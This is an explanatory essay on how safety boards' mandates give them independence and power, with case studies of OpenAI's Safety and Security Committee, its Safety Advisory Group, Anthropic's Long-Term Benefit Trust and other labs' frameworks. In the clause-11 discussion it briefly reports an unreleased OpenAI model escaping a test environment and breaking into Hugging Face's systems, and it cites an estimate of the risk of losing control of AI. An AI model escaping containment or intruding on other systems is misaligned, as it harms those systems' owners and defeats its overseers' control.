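# Safety boards without a statutory mandate: advisers to management or independent checks

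## What a safety board is and how to read its mandate

A safety board is a standing group that an organisation sets up to review the safety of its work. Hospitals, laboratories, engineering firms and AI companies have them, and may call them committees, councils, panels or advisory boards. In some fields a statute requires one. Elsewhere the organisation chooses to set one up, and decides who sits on it, what the members see and whether anyone has to listen to them.

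A safety board matters most when someone is under pressure to go ahead. Suppose the director of a laboratory must decide by Friday whether to start a large experiment. An investor will release the next payment only once the experiment begins, and the laboratory would lose its booking at a shared facility if it delayed. The laboratory's safety board has read the plans and wants another month of tests. Whether the director can start anyway depends on the board's mandate, the text that sets out what the board may see, decide and publish, and whom it serves.

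The mandate may make the committee an advisory body, which gives its opinion to a decision-maker who is free to reject it and go ahead anyway. Or it may make the committee an external check, which answers to someone other than the decision-maker and can stop, delay or publicly contest the decision. Whether the committee has statutory footing is a separate matter. It does if legislation establishes it and sets its powers, so that the organisation it oversees cannot abolish it or take those powers away.

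### Independence and power

An external check needs some independence from the decision-maker and some power over the decision. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, the political scientists Hanretty and Koop criticised earlier researchers for treating these as one property when they scored government regulators. An agency with few powers may use them without interference, while an agency with many may use them just as ministers wish. In their own data on 175 regulators, sole competence over a sector had almost no relation to the other legal signs of independence.

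All four combinations of independence and power exist. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, has both. Its charter (Oversight Board, 2023) makes the board's rulings on individual posts binding on Meta unless carrying them out could break the law, and it bars the trustees who oversee the board from removing a member because of a ruling.

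The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent accident investigator. Congress separated it completely from the Department of Transportation, but it has no authority to make anyone carry out its recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives a total of over 15,800 recommendations issued since 1967.

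An institutional review board, the committee that vets research on human subjects, has power but is not fully independent. It usually sits inside the hospital or university whose research it reviews, and many of its members are often colleagues of the researchers. *Review by institution*, a section of the US federal regulations in the eCFR, allows the institution's officials to reject research that the board has approved, but not to approve research that it hasn't.

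*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes a body with neither property, the Safety Advisory Group at the AI company OpenAI as it was at the time. The company's leadership appointed the members, who rotated every year and had no protection against removal. The group could escalate cases and recommend measures, but the leadership decided what to do, subject to a veto by the board of directors.

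Two of these four bodies have a basis in law, which gave the NTSB independence and the review board power but gave neither body both. The Oversight Board has some of each from private documents alone. A statute is therefore not enough to create a full check and, at least on paper, is not necessary for one.

### A legal definition of "advisory"

In the United States, "advisory" has a legal meaning for government committees. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, and the current text is in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024). The Act covers any committee, board, panel or similar group that the government establishes or uses to obtain advice or recommendations for the President, an agency or a federal officer, with a few exceptions, such as groups made up wholly of federal employees. Congress declared that these committees' function "should be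 advisory only". Unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, officials alone decide what action to take.

Congress denied these committees power but still wanted their judgment to be independent. It said that whoever creates one should include safeguards against inappropriate influence from the appointing authority or special interests. But the practical controls on committees work against that independence. A committee may meet only when a designated official calls or approves the meeting. That official or another must attend, and may adjourn the meeting whenever they think the public interest requires it. Most committees also lapse after two years unless someone renews them.

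Under the Act, advisory committee meetings are open by default and the public may inspect the committee's papers. When a presidential committee submits a public report, the President or a delegate has a year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. This is a form of the duty to respond, which is an obligation to accept advice or give reasons, usually in public, for refusing it. The Act imposes none of these requirements on a company that sets up an "advisory" board for its own use.

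### Seven questions to ask of any mandate

A body's name is a poor guide to what it can do. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, listed task forces, panels, commissions, working groups, boards, councils and conferences that all serve much the same practical purpose. The following questions about the body's mandate are more useful.

1. Whom does the body serve? Look for whoever receives its reports. The charter of a US federal advisory committee must name the agency or official to whom it reports. A board that reports only to the chief executive serves the chief executive, however often its charter mentions the public.

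2. Who appoints, pays and removes its members? The removal clause deserves the closest reading. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), removing a member takes a violation of the code of conduct, a two-thirds vote of the board, the approval of the managers who run its administration and the consent of the trustees. Appointment may tell a reader less than it seems to: in Hanretty and Koop's data, appointment by the executive was not a sign of low independence, although their subject was independence from politicians and not from a company. Money is harder to separate. Meta appoints the Oversight Board's trustees and, as Just Security pointed out in 2026, is the only contributor to the trust that funds it. Paying in advance softens the dependence. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, reported a commitment through 2028, following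 an earlier one of at least $30 million a year for three years.

3. What may it see? The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warned that an independent body without guaranteed access to AI models can evaluate only what it is allowed to see. Qualifying words matter here. Meta owes the Oversight Board the information "reasonably required" for a decision, within legal and privacy limits, which leaves room to argue about what is reasonable.

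4. When must the decision-maker consult it? A review board sees a study before it begins. The Oversight Board usually sees a post after Meta has ruled on it, and outside a particular case it gives a policy opinion only when Meta asks for one.

5. What effect does its word have? At the weakest, the decision-maker may ignore it. A promise to consider the advice is slightly stronger, and a duty to respond is stronger again. An approval right is a power under which an action may not go ahead without the body's consent. One body can have several levels of effect at once: the Oversight Board's rulings on posts bind Meta, while its recommendations oblige Meta only to consider them and to communicate openly about what it did as a result.

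6. Who may publish? The Oversight Board publishes its decisions itself, subject to data and privacy restrictions. Its members may not disclose Meta's confidential information unless both Meta and the board agree, so readers get the reasoning without necessarily getting all the evidence.

7. Who can change the mandate? Amending the Oversight Board's charter takes a majority of the individual trustees, a majority of the board, and Meta. If the decision-maker can amend the text alone, the answers to the other six questions hold only for as long as the decision-maker likes them.

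State auditors have drawn up a similar list. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), from INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, contains eight principles, including security of tenure, unrestricted access to information, freedom to decide the content and timing of reports, and financial autonomy. None of them corresponds to the fourth question, probably because auditors mostly examine money after someone has spent it. A safety board's mandate does need to cover it, because a right to approve experiments is of little use if the board's members hear of an experiment only once it is running.

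Many mandates leave some of the questions unanswered. Hanretty and Koop cautioned against automatically scoring silence in a statute as a lack of independence, since legislators may have thought the point too obvious to write down. Silence in a private charter deserves less benefit of the doubt, because the organisation starts with all the power and keeps whatever it does not give away. The Oversight Board's charter, for example, limits the board to expressly defined powers.

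### What can create a board without a statute

An organisation can write the same mandate into several kinds of instrument, and they differ in who could make it stick.

| Founding instrument | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Management decision | The managers who made it and the directors above them |
| Board resolution | The board of directors, which can usually repeal it by another vote |
| Bylaws | Directors and shareholders, in court if need be, until someone with the power to amend the bylaws does so |
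| Contract | The other party, often for compensation and not for performance |
| Trust | The trustees, and any person whom the trust or a court appoints to enforce it |
| Agreement with a prosecutor or regulator | The prosecutor or regulator, typically by reviving the case or seeking a penalty |
| Public pledge | Usually nobody directly, though a regulator or investors might act if the pledge misled people |

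The details depend on where the company is incorporated, and Delaware is the usual reference point for large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors may delegate its powers to a committee, but only directors can sit on it. A panel of outside scientists therefore cannot be such a committee. It can advise the directors, who are legally protected when they rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care. A company can give outsiders the directors' own powers through its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. A contract is less secure, because under the Code a contract that empowers an agent to act for the company remains subject to the rule that directors manage the company, where that rule applies.

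If a trust exists for a purpose rather than for named beneficiaries, no beneficiary can sue when the trustees neglect that purpose. Delaware addresses this with an "enforcer", a term that Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) traces to a law of August 2025. The trust's terms can name the enforcer. If nobody is available, the Delaware Code allows the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to appoint one. A petitioner normally needs more than a general public interest in the trust's purpose, so a concerned citizen would probably not qualify.

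Organisations can also combine instruments. The AI company Anthropic has a trust whose appointees now hold a majority on its board of directors, as Oversight Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) observed in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. The Oversight Board rests on a trust, a company that the trust created, a service contract with Meta, a charter and bylaws. If its governing documents conflict, the trust agreement prevails, then the company's own agreement, then the charter, then the bylaws, so the charter has to be read alongside the two agreements that override it.

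### One charter, rewritten

Here is an invented charter for the safety panel of an invented laboratory. It creates a pure adviser.

> The Director establishes a Safety Panel to advise the Director on the laboratory's projects. The Director appoints its members each year, sets their fees and may end an appointment at any time. The Panel reviews the documents that the Director sends it. The Director may consult the Panel before a project starts. The Director will consider the Panel's advice. Members keep that advice confidential. The Director may amend this charter.

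The following edits turn the adviser into a check.

| Clause | New wording | Answer that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The Panel reviews projects on behalf of the people they could harm, and reports to the trustees of the Safety Trust. | Whom it serves |
| Members | The trustees appoint members for a single four-year term, pay them from the trust's funds and may remove them only for misconduct. | Who appoints, pays and removes |
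| Information | The Panel may read any safety record and question any employee. | What it may see |
| Timing | The Director submits every hazardous project at least thirty days before the planned start. | When the Director must consult it |
| Effect | No hazardous project starts without the Panel's written approval. | What effect its word has |
| Publicity | The Panel publishes its decisions and reasons, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous technical detail. | Who may publish |
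| Amendment | Changes to this charter need the consent of the Director, the trustees and a majority of the Panel. | Who can change the mandate |

Real organisations make edits like these one or two at a time. Before the Oversight Board opened, people whom Facebook (now Meta) had consulted worried that the company could remove members. The revised text, shown in Facebook's *Public Consultation Report* (2019), gave that power to the trust. OpenAI changed the effect clause for its safety committee in 2024. The committee went from making recommendations to having the power to delay a release, Engadget reported in *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

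Changing only one clause can strengthen a body in one respect and leave it weak in another. If the laboratory adopts only the new effect clause, the panel gains an approval right, but a director who expects a refusal can replace the members first. If it adopts only the new members clause, the panel resembles the NTSB, whose members are secure in their posts but whose advice is easy to ignore. The publicity clause matters more than it may appear to, because members who can publish a dissent can contest a decision they have no power to stop. Under a milder version of the effect clause, the director keeps the final decision but must either follow the panel's advice or publish reasons for refusing it within ten days.

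The amendment clause protects the other six only if management cannot withdraw the document that contains it. If the director issues the new charter as an ordinary management decision, the next director can withdraw all of it, including the amendment clause. To prevent that, the laboratory would have to place the members' pay and tenure in a trust that it cannot revoke, and its owners would have to write the panel's approval right into a document that the director cannot change.

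## What the AI companies' safety bodies are allowed to do

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has rewritten the mandate of its main safety board twice. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 as an adviser, with the chief executive among its members. Since October 2025 it has had the right to approve the company's safety decisions, and its chair has not sat on the company's own board. OpenAI has promised a state attorney general that it will keep both arrangements. Other AI companies have given their safety bodies less power or different powers.

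### From recommendations to the power to delay

When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the organisation whose decisions they reviewed.

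The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. The full board would consider the results, and OpenAI would then publish an update on the recommendations it had adopted. OpenAI did not promise to explain why it rejected any recommendations, so its commitment fell short of a duty to respond. The committee's members were well informed, but they were not all well placed to judge the company independently. The head of security, for example, didn't need a right of access to the company's security records, but was not the ideal judge of whether its security was good enough.

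The review produced a different committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) named Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman and the five employees had left. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases and send it regular reports, including on models already in use. The committee would approve the framework for deciding whether a model was ready to launch, and could delay a release while safety concerns remained.

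Removing employees from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also had a legal benefit. Delaware allows only directors to serve on board committees, so the original committee, which included employees, could hardly have done more than advise.

The announcement said the SSC would exercise the power to delay "along with the full board", which might mean that the committee could act alone or that it needed the other directors to agree. A few months later, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described the power as the SSC's, without mentioning the full board. Neither document explained who would decide that a concern had been resolved.

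### The agreement with California

The next change came out of a dispute over OpenAI's structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by lawyers and advocates who had opposed the proposal, the plan would have confined the nonprofit to charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, both examined the plan.

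In October 2025 they accepted a revised version. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return for the state not objecting, including the safety terms in clauses 8 to 11.

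Under Clause 8, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, whereas on most questions they balance it against shareholders' interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The company's certificate of incorporation must contain the mission-only rule, which extends to everything the SSC's members do in that role.

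The rule governs the directors' reasons but not the decision they reach. For example, a model might be nearly ready when a less careful competitor is about to release a similar one. One director might think the mission calls for another month of tests. Another might think it calls for releasing first so that the more careful company stays ahead, which would also suit the shareholders. Both could be sincere, and a court would struggle to show that either was thinking about money. Not For Private Gain welcomed the rule but regretted that it did not cover other areas where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

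Clause 9 keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit, with the authority that the nonprofit's board granted it in a written resolution of 15 September 2024, the day before the public announcement. The company and the nonprofit must also sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, in line with practice before the restructuring. OpenAI must promptly send the attorney general the contract and any material amendment.

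Outsiders can't read either document. Not For Private Gain (2026), which went through OpenAI's commitments one by one eleven months later, noted that OpenAI had not published the resolution or disclosed anything about the contract, including whether it was still in place. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security matter. The release of a powerful new model surely is one, but it's unclear whether a contract with the Pentagon is, and the group asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC had reviewed its Pentagon contract.

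The contract would also be difficult to enforce. If the company ignored the SSC, the nonprofit would be the party with a right to complain. But nearly all of the nonprofit's directors are also directors of the company, so they would be complaining about a decision they had made or allowed as company directors. The agreement with California matters partly because it gives somebody else a reason to step in.

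Clause 10 requires the SSC's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and stay off the company's. Kolter, who kept the post, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. This right is broad, but it does not cover problems that managers keep from the directors. Clause 13 offers some help by requiring the company to supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff and services it reasonably needs. The nonprofit's board settles disagreements over what is reasonable. Critics have nonetheless found no public sign that the SSC has its own staff.

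Clause 11 gives the SSC its strongest power. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. It needs this power because OpenAI can change what those thresholds demand. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's published safety framework, allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a similarly capable model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

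The clause mentions halting releases but not halting training or internal use. This could matter a good deal, because an unreleased model was among those that escaped an OpenAI test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The SSC oversees the development of models as well as their deployment, and the approval right in clause 9 may be broad enough to cover a training run, but the published wording is unclear on this.

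If OpenAI breaks these promises, the attorney general can go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both parties accept in clause 24. The agreement sets no fine, so a judge would have to choose a remedy. OpenAI cannot withdraw by itself, because clause 27 requires both parties' written consent to end the agreement, which is stronger protection against unilateral change than most private mandates have.

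The protection is weaker for smaller changes. Under clause 11, the nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but it does not need the attorney general's approval, and there is no minimum notice period. Clause 19 sets a 21-day minimum for other events, such as a change of control or of the company's mission. The attorney general would have a strong case against removing the SSC's power to halt releases, because OpenAI agreed that the SSC would keep that power, but a narrower definition of "safety and security" would be harder to contest.

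The agreement gives the SSC no express right to publish anything. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company figures must be available every quarter, but the agreement doesn't require such meetings with the SSC. The Oversight Board routinely publishes its rulings on Meta. By contrast, Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit in May 2026 revealed that the SSC had formally asked for two delays.

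### Delaware's conditions and the two boards

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained much the same terms. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Under her conditions, the SSC stays in the nonprofit, has authority over the safety practices of OpenAI and its affiliates, and can halt releases. The same rule about the chair applies. She is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

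Neither set of conditions does much to separate the two boards. At the time of the restructuring, the nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* justified this overlap as a way to let the mission and commercial success advance together and to avoid "fragmented governance". The second reason has some merit. Two boards with different members and different information could give managers conflicting instructions, and a nonprofit board without information from inside the company might exercise its powers badly.

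A check requires some separation between the overseer and the company it oversees. Not For Private Gain argued that if the directors who serve on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards turned out to be loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the company's board would be effectively meaningless. The agreement's remedy is annual training to remind these directors which duties they owe to which body. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

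All SSC members except the chair may also sit on the company's board. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone, the other three members named in 2024, all sat on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards after the restructuring. The California agreement does not protect individual members from removal. The nonprofit's board could presumably replace any of them, including Kolter, the chair, provided that the new chair was also outside the company's board. Shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain. A committee member dismissed this way would not automatically lose their SSC seat, since that comes from the nonprofit.

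Both states required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI's first appointments in 2026 didn't meet this requirement. The OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, would join both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that their firms are prominent customers that OpenAI profiles on its website.

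In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and to the SSC. On the company's board he is only a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded a nonprofit research organisation and worked for the US government's AI testing body. He remains a senior adviser there, where he will take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

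Christiano's appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition, which requires at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. California's wording is stricter if read literally. Clause 14 calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was not a director when the parties signed. On that reading, one of the directors serving on both boards had to give up their company seat by late October 2026. The Foundation linked Christiano's appointment to the 2025 commitments in its announcement but did not claim that the appointment fulfilled this one.

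Christiano seems unlikely to defer to the company out of habit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at roughly 15% over three years. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify, and said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised its practices. His views strengthen the committee while he is on it, but the mandate gives him no more security than any other member.

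### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's other safety body, the Safety Advisory Group, advises the managers whom the SSC oversees. The group consists of internal safety leaders from across the company. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* from April 2025.

The group works from two reports. One of them, the Capabilities Report, contains the results of automated tests that staff run before OpenAI deploys a frontier model. The tests look for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The group uses the results to judge whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while "Critical" capability could create new ones. If the results are inconclusive, the group can ask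 for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study by outside experts.

A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one with Critical capability needs them during development as well. Staff describe the planned safeguards and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its proposals should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which suits an adviser better than an inspector.

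The group has some influence beyond its advice. When it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model, the group has the final say, so managers can't keep a doubtful case from it by declaring the case out of scope. It may also seek independent experts' opinions on the evidence. Any OpenAI employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information, so staff could find out if leaders rejected its advice.

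OpenAI's leadership can still reject the safety advisory group's advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that leadership can even make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) then checks leadership's decisions. It can review them and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. The advisory group's reports may well be the best evidence the SSC has for its review.

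The group's mandate is less secure than the SSC's because it rests on the company's own framework. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting that framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A few months earlier the company had published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain found that this document leaves out the group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it breaks the newer framework, but the group's main tasks appear only in the older one, which carries no such penalties.

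### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect a majority of its board. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic described five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. The trustees elect their own successors, which keeps management from filling the trust with allies, but because terms are short, a trustee who falls out with the others could soon be replaced.

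The 2023 terms gave the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. They also allowed a large supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe for an untested arrangement, which is reasonable, but it means that the shareholders the trust is supposed to restrain could rewrite it.

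Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) reported that the trust would keep electing most of the board and that its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. The trust's power has no expiry date but can be amended. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share. This will end once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. Ordinary investors will have very little influence over the trust or the founders. How the founders' vote counts towards amending the trust may therefore matter more than the trustees' formal independence.

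Anthropic's trust elects directors, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made deployment decisions under the May 2025 version of the company's safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues assessed. They shared these decisions with the board and the trust before going ahead, along with the report on safeguards and the feedback they had received. The company consulted the trust about changes to the framework, and the board approved them. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026.

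If the trustees read such a report and concluded that a release planned for later that week was unsafe, they could object but, unlike the SSC, could not block it themselves. The chief executive would be unwise to ignore them, since they choose most of the board. If the chief executive did ignore them, they would have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace some directors and hope the new ones acted in time.

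The trust's power to elect directors does reach further than the SSC's approval right. A board can dismiss a chief executive, change a budget or turn down an investor, none of which clearly falls within that right. The trust may also influence decisions that its trustees never see, because directors know who elected them. The OpenAI Foundation has both kinds of power on paper, since it appoints the company's directors and its committee can stop a release, but mostly the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's.

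| Question | Safety and Security Committee | Safety Advisory Group | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | OpenAI's nonprofit and its mission | OpenAI's leadership | Anthropic's public purpose |
| Who chooses its members | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI's leadership, as of 2024 | The trustees |
| What it sees | Safety briefings; the chair also gets what company directors get | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | The same kinds of report, under the 2025 framework |
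| What it can do about a release | Halt it | Recommend for or against it | Object, and later replace directors |
| Who can change its mandate | The nonprofit, within limits agreed with California | OpenAI, by revising its framework | Shareholders, by a large supermajority under the 2023 terms |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, relies on internal councils. Its *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) described two. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of very advanced AI and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which two senior managers chaired at the time, reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's principles for AI.

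Councils like these can have a lot of influence over what the company does because their leaders are among its most senior people. For the same reason, they are not external checks. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's safety framework referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without making clear whether these bodies had an advisory or an oversight role. A reader of the framework can't tell what would happen if a council opposed a launch that the chief executive wanted.

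Meta's framework mentions a specific leadership team that takes part in decisions, and it allows for consulting outside experts where relevant. The study found no oversight role in the framework for a board committee or any other governing body. Meta has given the Oversight Board binding power over individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, but this framework gives no outside body comparable power over the company's AI models.

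At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the study found neither a committee to advise management nor any system for reporting risks to senior managers and the board. Under its framework, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in an emergency, but it is not required to, and no safety body has a say in the decision.

### How twelve companies' frameworks score

These comparisons come from a study by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria, adapted mostly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the practice, 50% if it addresses the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 90% if it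 addresses it excellently and in detail. One researcher gave the initial scores for governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

Overall scores were low, from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Three of the criteria bear directly on safety boards:

| Company | Board committee overseeing risk decisions | Governing body outside the board | Committee advising management |
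|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| Microsoft, Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta, NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Four of the twelve companies scored zero on all three criteria, and only OpenAI, Naver and Anthropic scored above 25% on any of them. Naver, a South Korean internet company, matched OpenAI because it states that its board or risk management committee makes the final decisions. The study did not test whether such a committee was independent of management or had ever refused anything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that they assessed whether a framework contains a commitment and could not tell how well it works. A company might therefore score well while ignoring its own framework, and would score badly if its practices were strong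 but unpublished.

OpenAI's score of zero for having a governing body outside the board also looks odd after the restructuring. The study scored the April 2025 framework, which describes the SSC as a committee of "the OpenAI Board". Since October 2025 OpenAI has had two boards, and the SSC belongs to the one that does not run the company. If the study had scored the agreement with California instead, OpenAI would have deserved some credit, though less than full credit because the boards share directors. OpenAI had still not updated the framework to reflect the change when Not For Private Gain examined it in September 2026.

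SaferAI may also have a conflict of interest. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third overall. This connection did not help G42 on the criteria in the table. G42 scored 90% on a separate criterion, for having a management risk committee, but that committee consists of the company's own executives and lawyers.

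All twelve companies scored zero on another criterion, which was whether their frameworks committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference or suppression. This included Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the highest overall scores.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for an independent committee of the board, which most of these frameworks lacked. It carries no penalties, and its target for completing a first compliance review is 31 January 2027.

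A company could satisfy such a provision with a committee much like the SSC of September 2024, which was made up of directors who did not work for the company and could delay a release. It could also meet the requirement to be "independent" with directors who only receive reports. Either way, the board could usually dissolve the committee by another vote. OpenAI would have to answer to California if it took away the SSC's power to halt releases. A company whose committee was based only on the accord would face a poor review and any embarrassment that followed.

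## The case for a body that advises the person who decides

There is a good case for safety boards that cannot block anything, even though it may look as though managers have arranged to ignore them. The case rests on what people will tell the board, how early they will do so, and who has to answer for the decision.

Suppose a technician in the laboratory whose director faces a Friday deadline notices that a pressure valve sometimes sticks, which may or may not matter. If the safety board only advises, the technician loses little by mentioning the valve over lunch. If the board can stop the experiment, colleagues might lose a month of work, and the laboratory an investor's payment, because of the same remark. The technician may then keep quiet until the evidence is firm, and managers may ask staff to clear everything with them before talking to the board.

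Managers can also consult an adviser earlier, with a rough sketch, when changing a valve takes almost no work. If they need a board's approval, they have an incentive to show it a finished proposal with the doubts removed, and by then changing the valve means taking the machine apart.

An adviser can also be someone with a stake in the work. The people who understand a new machine best have often built it or want to use it. The physicist Francesco Calogero conceded this in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001), although he was criticising a panel of such people. A director can listen to enthusiasts and allow for some of their bias, but giving them a binding vote is riskier, so a board with power may have to turn away some of the best experts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group benefits from such inside knowledge.

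Finally, a board that only advises leaves one person responsible for the decision. If an experiment that needed the board's consent goes wrong, the director can point to the board's approval, and the board can reply that it relied on the director's information. A board with a veto may also refuse too often, because people will blame its members for an accident but hardly ever for delaying a discovery by a year.

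The argument from candour is the least secure of these. The technician might just as easily see no point in telling a board that can't do anything. Which effect is stronger depends on how far the people involved want the same things, and economists have modelled this.

### How an adviser can end up deciding

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the actual influence over it. In their model, a principal holds the right to decide, and an agent investigates and makes a recommendation. Here the principal is the laboratory's director and the agent is its safety committee.

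The director can choose one of several projects or do nothing. The projects all look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would be very harmful. The director has a probability E of learning what every project would bring, and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the committee, with probability e. Either can raise its probability by working harder, but the extra effort is a burden.

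An informed director picks the project they like best, whatever the committee thinks. If only the committee is informed, it recommends its own favourite and the director accepts, since overruling it would mean choosing blindly. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The committee's view therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that the committee is informed and the director is not.

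Suppose that E is 0.3 because the director is busy, and e is 0.8 because the committee is diligent. The committee has no right to decide anything, but it then prevails in 56% of cases (0.7 × 0.8). The director makes an independent choice in 30%, and nothing happens in the remaining 14%.

The committee's influence depends heavily on how much the director knows. If E rises to 0.9, an equally diligent committee prevails only 8% of the time. It would probably also become less diligent, because its work matters less when the director is more likely to know the answer already. In the model, the committee works until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is its benefit from getting its favourite project.

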